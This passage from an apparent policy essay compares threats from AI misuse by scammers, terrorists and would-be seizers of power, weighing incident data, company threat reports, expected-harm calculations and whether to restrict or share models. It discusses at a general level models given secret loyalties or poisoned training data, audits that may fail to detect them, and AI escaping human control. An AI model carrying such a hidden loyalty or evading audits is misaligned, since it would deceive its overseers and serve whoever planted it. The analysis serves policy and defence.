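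The 61% calls for caution because Huwyler's definition of misuse includes uses that are merely unintended or unethical, and even employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval. The paper is also inconsistent, since it earlier names unreliable answers and bias as the most common problems. Huwyler suspects that there are few recorded cases of bias because companies rarely disclose them. The same probably applies to poisoning. A fake video of a celebrity is public from the start, whereas a company might never discover tampering with its training data, and would have little reason to announce it if it did.

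Incident counts are also a poor measure of harm, because a database could list the dating-app studio's conversations with thousands of people as one incident and a single fake photograph as another.

### What companies' threat reports leave out

AI companies can see much more than journalists because they have the user's requests, often over weeks. They can tell which stages of an attack the user wanted help with and where the model refused. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore some of the best evidence on how attackers work, but much weaker evidence on how many attackers there are.

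The reports cover only the misuse that a company notices in its own products and chooses to publish. Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in 2024 that no outside body had checked how much misuse the companies' monitoring would catch. A company also often doesn't know what happens after the conversation. It may know that a user asked for a hundred social media posts, but not whether anyone read them.

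Trends are especially hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a chatbot every year. The company catches 10% of them in the first year and, after improving its monitoring, 20% in the second. It reports that bans have doubled from 100 to 200, although misuse hasn't changed. If attackers had learned to hide better instead, bans could have fallen while misuse grew.

The people a company catches, such as the Chinese user who pasted internal reports into ChatGPT, may be more careless than those it misses. Collecting more cases from the same careless group doesn't correct this bias, and it may make the resulting estimate look more reliable than it is.

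Investigators can reduce these gaps by interviewing former members of criminal groups, reading leaked chats and watching criminal forums, none of which depends on an AI company detecting misuse. The interviews with scam workers and former Boko Haram members had this advantage, though people who leave a group and agree to talk are not a random sample either.

### Rare disasters and hidden successes

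For the worst harms, there may be no recorded cases whether the danger is large or small. In the invented example, AI tripled the rate of successful attacks from 0.006 a year to 0.018. The chance of seeing no successful attack in four years would be about 98% at the lower rate and 93% at the higher one, so four years without one would be almost no help in deciding which rate was right. Even if AI had raised the rate to 0.18 a year, thirty times the original, the chance of seeing none in four years would still be about 49%.

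A record with no successful attacks is stronger evidence against frequent disasters than against rare ones. If successful attacks happened once a year on average, the chance of four years without one would be only about 2%. But a disaster that kills a million people would matter even if it were rare.

Concealment causes a different problem, because the harmful event may already have happened. Nobody has publicly identified a leading AI model with a deliberately planted secret loyalty, but that is more reassuring if auditors were likely to find one. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular model has a secret loyalty, and auditors then find nothing. The chance falls to about 1% if the audit would have caught 90% of such loyalties, but only to about 9% if it would have caught 10%. Testers can estimate an audit's success rate by planting loyalties in practice models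 and counting how many the auditors find.

Failed attempts can provide some of the missing evidence. Airlines and hospitals record near misses as well as accidents, and Goldstein and Sastry suggest that AI incident databases could learn from this. When a group plans an attack with AI's help but can't carry it out, the case still provides information about the first stages of an attack and about how many groups are trying. Companies and police forces have records of many of these cases, but also have reasons to keep them secret. Goldstein and Sastry cite a proposal to let people report incidents anonymously to a trusted outside body, which might persuade more of them to share what they know.

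## Why threat models rank the actors differently

An AI company's safety policy can easily give the impression that terrorists and hackers are the main danger. The same company's threat reports would make scammers and propagandists look worse, and research on coups would point to the person who runs the company. Much of this disagreement arises because the documents address different questions, cover different periods and count different things as harm, rather than because they dispute the facts.

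### The three kinds of actor side by side

Most entries in this comparison are rough judgements, because only fraud happens often enough for anyone to count it.

| | People who want money | People who want mass harm or terror | People who want power |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many | Many thousands, some in large syndicates | Few, and very few who want mass death | Few with the means to take over a state, but many officials and contractors who serve them |
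| How often they act | Constantly | Rarely, and mostly on a small scale | Surveillance and propaganda daily; attempts to seize a state rarely |
| Worst plausible harm | Billions of dollars in losses, or hospitals shut down by extortion | An engineered epidemic that kills millions | A lasting dictatorship, perhaps over more than one country |
| Access to AI | Ordinary accounts, stolen keys and open-weight models | Much the same, usually with less money | Often lawful access to the best models, sometimes without safeguards |
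| Whether punishment deters them | Partly, but many work where arrest is unlikely | Hardly, if they expect to die; more, if they have a movement to protect | Yes, unless they expect to win |
| How visible the harm is | Victims notice the loss but often not the AI | Obvious after an attack, hidden before it | Propaganda often surfaces; a secret loyalty might not |
| Who could stop them | AI companies, banks, phone companies and police | AI companies, suppliers of materials, police and intelligence services | Courts, legislatures, employees and soldiers who refuse orders, rival companies and other states |

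People who plot a coup risk prison mainly if they fail, because success would put them in charge of the prosecutors. Foreign governments have more to fear from each other than from the law. Banerjee and Aarne expect them to worry about retaliation and to save the few secret software flaws they know of for the most valuable targets. A foreign terrorist organisation that tampered with American AI would risk a military response that could destroy the organisation.

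AI might replace soldiers and officials, who are among the people best placed to stop a coup. Scammers and terrorists have no comparable way to remove the banks and police forces that obstruct them.

Harm from one kind of actor can also make another more dangerous. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the spread of weapons could interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a terrorist attack might lead a frightened legislature to give the president emergency powers and to scrutinise the government's use of AI less closely. An analyst who counted only the attack's deaths would miss this effect and might rank terrorists too low.

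### What each published ranking is about

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a national security formula that defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the actors' intentions and abilities, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence covers the harm that follows. Analysts who focus on different parts of this formula can easily rank different actors first.

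| Ranking | Who comes first | Question | Period | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Aarne | States | Who is likely to tamper with a leading model? | Now and the near future | Damage to US national security |
| Davidson and colleagues | Leaders of AI projects | Who could most easily give AI a secret loyalty and use it to take power? | Once AI outperforms top human experts | The illegitimate seizure of a state |
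| AI companies' safety policies | People who want to use AI for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Which abilities need checking before release? | The next few models | Mass deaths or enormous financial losses |
| AI companies' threat reports | Scammers, hackers and propagandists | Whom did the company catch? | Recent months | Misuse of the company's own products |

Banerjee and Aarne write for the US government and focus on threat, meaning who has the motive, money and skill to tamper with AI. They rank insiders and terrorists below states. They leave out criminals, which makes sense because a fraud that emptied the savings of ten thousand pensioners would hardly count as damage to national security.

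Davidson and colleagues pay more attention to vulnerability, especially the opportunity an executive would have once AI had replaced the employees who might object.

The two rankings are more similar than they look. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that a sudden leap in AI's abilities would tempt executives to abuse their position, and they cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as companies where powerful people escaped proper oversight. The rankings differ mainly in timing, since a foreign service can try to poison a model today, while an executive's best opportunity would come later.

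Safety policies start with how much harm a threat could cause. Zhang explains that a company might limit access to verified users if a model crosses a lower threshold of ability, and might not release it to the public at all if it crosses a higher one. Nearly all published policies set such thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

Release policies based on specific abilities don't fit fraud well. No single ability makes a model useful to a scammer, and a policy about the next release can't do much about models that write friendly messages, which have been on sale for years. Companies also have little incentive to name their own chief executives as a threat.

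Threat reports record what people have already done with a company's products, so they mostly cover common crimes and can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A company's policy and its threat reports can therefore rank different actors first without contradicting each other.

Some threat models are also hard to compare because they depend on assumptions about the future. Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades and asks what could still go wrong. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI will surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. Neither Bales nor Davidson and colleagues estimate how likely their assumption is. If such AI had a 20% chance of arriving, and a coup had a 10% chance of happening if it did, the overall chance would be 2%. Comparing the 10% directly with today's fraud would make the coup look five times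 as likely as it is.

### How the measure of harm changes the order

The next table gives invented figures for one threat of each kind. The last three rows measure the harm in different ways.

| Invented example | Fraud | Mass attack | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | Certain | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Harm if it happens | 1 million people lose $20,000 each | 10 million people die | 100 million people live under a dictatorship for 30 years, and 200,000 die |
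| People harmed in most years | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Expected deaths per year | Almost none | 10,000 | 100 |
| Expected years of life under dictatorship, per year of risk | 0 | 0 | 1.5 million |

Scammers rank first by number of people harmed in an ordinary year. Terrorists rank first by expected deaths, because a 0.1% chance of a mass attack that kills 10 million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. Power-seeking actors rank first by loss of freedom.

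Comparing fraud with mass death requires a common unit. Suppose a government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death. The mass attack then costs the equivalent of

10,000 × $10 million = $100 billion a year,

which is five times the $20 billion lost to fraud. But if the yearly chance of an attack is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, its cost falls to $10 billion, half as much as fraud. The two are equal at 0.02%, or one chance in 5,000 a year.

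Nobody has measured the real probability well enough to say which side of that line it is on.

The ranking can also depend on whether analysts count all the harm or only what AI adds. If AI accounts for a tenth of the fraud and half the chance of a mass attack, it adds $2 billion a year in fraud and the equivalent of $50 billion a year in attacks. Counting only the harm AI adds therefore raises the cost of mass attacks from five times that of fraud to 25 times.

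For a seizure of power, the result depends heavily on how long the dictatorship would last. If it lasted three hundred years, the last figure in the table would be ten times larger. Davidson and colleagues think rulers might use AI to keep power indefinitely. If the harm has no end, even a tiny probability puts this threat above all the others, and the calculation stops being useful.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

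This is a strong objection to treating 0.1% as a finding, but a weaker one to calculating which number would change the decision, which here is 0.02%. Governments have to spend their money on something in the meantime, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that waiting for definitive evidence may carry its own risks.

The largest threat isn't always the best one to spend money on. Suppose $1 billion could cut the hypothetical fraud losses by 20%, saving $4 billion a year. If the same $1 billion reduced the yearly chance of a mass attack only from 0.1% to 0.099%, it would prevent 100 expected deaths a year, worth $1 billion. Fighting fraud would then be the better investment, even though the mass attack is the larger threat.

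### Restricting powerful models or sharing them

The ranking of actors matters most when protecting against one helps another. If only a few institutions have the most capable AI models, terrorists and criminals will find it hard to get one, but anyone inside those institutions who wanted to take over the country would face opponents with much weaker AI. Sharing the models widely would reduce that insider's advantage but also make the models easier for terrorists and criminals to get.

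The case for restriction is that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and such models can perform almost as well as the best closed ones. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons.

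A small number of developers would also be easier to supervise. Davidson and colleagues are wary of merging AI development into one national project, but accept that it could reduce the pressure to race, allow more investment in safety and make it harder for foreign governments to steal models.

They argue that nobody outside such a project could check its work, because outsiders would know far less about how to create or detect secret loyalties. The project's own audits would be unreliable too, because the AI systems carrying them out might have the same loyalty. If the army and government bought all their AI from this one supplier, a single corrupted model could affect both.

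Narayanan and Kapoor add a security argument for sharing. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and reliance on a few AI models could create the same weakness. They also doubt that restrictions can last, since many organisations already know how to build capable models. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls to a third of its previous level each year. If computing is the main cost, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about

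$1 billion ÷ 3³ ≈ $37 million

after three years. Many governments and companies, and a few very rich criminals, could afford that.

If restrictions only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, they protect people from terrorists for a limited time, which is valuable if defenders use it well. But while the restrictions last, they also give whoever has the ability a temporary monopoly on it. That might be all a coup plotter needs, because a successful coup could make the monopoly permanent.

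The same conflict can arise inside a single company. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that companies split the work on training-data filters among separate teams, so that no insider knows how to get past all the filters. They acknowledge that this gives more power to the few researchers who understand the whole system.

### Access for some people

Companies and governments can share a model with selected users instead of keeping it to themselves or releasing it to everyone. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability but gave some defenders access. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), a working draft from July, cites a report by Mozilla that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Early access gave Mozilla a chance to fix them before attackers could find them with a similar model.

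Davidson and colleagues would share different abilities with different people:

- Several government bodies would oversee military abilities, but few people would have access to them.
- Hacking abilities would go first to people who protect critical systems, with several parties watching how they used them.
- A company's employees and outside auditors would share its AI research abilities, so that an executive couldn't use them alone to create a loyalty that nobody else could detect.
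- Most people could use AI for strategic advice, since a plotter would gain less from it if opponents had it too.

This is more convincing than a single rule for all powerful AI, because a terrorist gains much less from a model's help with political strategy than from its help with weapons. But it may be hard to put into practice if one general-purpose model has all four abilities.

The number of institutions with access also matters. As an invented example, suppose each institution has an independent 1% chance per year of letting a dangerous model leak. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1% with one institution, about 3% with three, about 10% with ten and almost 100% with a thousand. Going from one institution to three adds about two percentage points to the risk, but gives two more institutions the means to notice and resist an attempt to seize power. Going from ten to a thousand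 makes a leak almost certain and probably adds much less protection against a coup.

This argument for a handful of institutions works only if they are independent. Three agencies whose directors all obey the same president provide little more protection than one. Davidson and colleagues therefore want to include legislators from all the major parties, outside auditors and, for some abilities, foreign governments. A government also needs independent suppliers to check one company's model against another's. A single national project would rule out that check.

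Whoever decides which users to trust also gains power. An AI company could reject a critic as a security risk, or a government could approve only researchers who support its policies. An independent body could hear appeals, though it would need access to some of the sensitive information used in those decisions.

Davidson and colleagues warn that withholding a dangerous ability from everyone works only if nobody can get around the restriction. If one executive could, the restriction would give that executive exclusive access.

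Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise will work. They think protecting against an AI system that escapes human control requires concentrating power, while protecting against people who misuse AI requires spreading it out. They are right that no arrangement can do both perfectly. For misuse alone, though, limited sharing seems better than either extreme, at least until open-weight models catch up and people no longer need anyone's permission for access.

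### Defences outside the AI system

Rescorla argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is already impractical, because they can turn to open-weight models. Banning these models in one country wouldn't help much, because criminals could still get copies from elsewhere. Rescorla thinks restrictions would at best leave sophisticated users slightly behind those with the leading models, so governments should put more effort into limiting what attackers can achieve with AI.

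The right defence depends on the harm. People often recognise a relative by voice, which AI can now imitate. Rescorla cites a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after hearing a fake recording of her daughter, who was supposedly in legal trouble. Phone companies could verify callers' numbers and names and give clearer warnings when they can't. A scammer could still claim to be calling from a borrowed phone, so Rescorla doesn't expect a complete solution.

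Rescorla would give priority to protecting hospitals, power, water and transport from cyberattacks, along with free software that many organisations use but few pay to maintain. AI can help by rewriting old programs in safer programming languages. One company used an Anthropic model to convert Bun, a widely used tool for running programs, in less than two weeks. It isn't clear that such rewrites are more secure overall, because people can't carefully review so much new code.

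For chemical and biological weapons, Rescorla relies on controls in the physical world, such as restricting ingredients and detecting suspicious orders. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument and add that these controls work whether an attacker learned the method from a chatbot, a website or a book.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risks. Writing in November, they expected highly capable models to remain widely available and did not think training models to behave well could be the only protection. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly warns that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life.

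Resilience has the advantage of not requiring agreement on how to rank the actors. A hospital with good backups can recover faster from an attack, whether by extortionists, terrorists or a foreign state. Better disease surveillance would help against both natural and engineered epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience also includes a free press and whistleblower protections, which could help expose an abuse of power.

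But Rescorla's argument is about sophisticated users, and many criminals are not sophisticated, such as the scam workers using ordinary ChatGPT accounts. A refusal or a ban still slows them down, even if they eventually switch to another model. Rescorla accepts that safeguards are modestly effective on models that companies run themselves. This supports the view in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that societal adaptation should complement restrictions on AI rather than replace them.

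Resilience also takes time and money. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought automated searches for software flaws tended to help defenders more than attackers. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because they can find and use a flaw before the software's owner repairs it. Both could be right, since a program has a limited number of flaws and attackers could have the advantage only until defenders fix them.

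Poorer organisations may suffer most in the meantime. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation expects them to have much more trouble than large companies deploying defences quickly enough, and plans to spend significant resources helping them. Some governments have also begun working on the problem. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a team that studies how people use advanced AI and develops protections for use outside AI companies.

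Defences such as securing hospitals and verifying phone calls are weakest against a government that turns on its own citizens, because they don't stop a president who already controls the police. Protection against a coup depends more on courts, legislatures and armed forces that no single person can command.

### Harms that society cannot absorb

The main objection to relying on resilience is that it assumes somebody will be able to recover. A bank can refund a customer and a company can restore its files, but nobody can reverse 10 million deaths. Bales is concerned with even worse outcomes that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dictatorship. Society usually improves its defences after a disaster, but it might not be able to after one of these.

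A dictatorship would be especially hard to recover from because it could take over the institutions that would normally restore democracy. Davidson and colleagues point out that if the rulers controlled only one country, other countries might be able to stop them from making their power permanent. A global dictatorship would leave nobody outside to intervene.

This is a good reason not to depend on recovery, but not every defence has to be part of the AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience includes making harm less likely after a dangerous ability has spread, as well as limiting the damage. A supplier who refuses to sell a dangerous ingredient can prevent an epidemic, even if the buyer has an unrestricted model.

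The objection also doesn't settle how widely to share powerful AI. Giving one institution sole control might reduce the risk of an engineered epidemic but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and society might be unable to recover from either. Some precautions avoid this tradeoff. For example, Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. This wouldn't give terrorists access to anything, so it makes sense whichever danger is greater.
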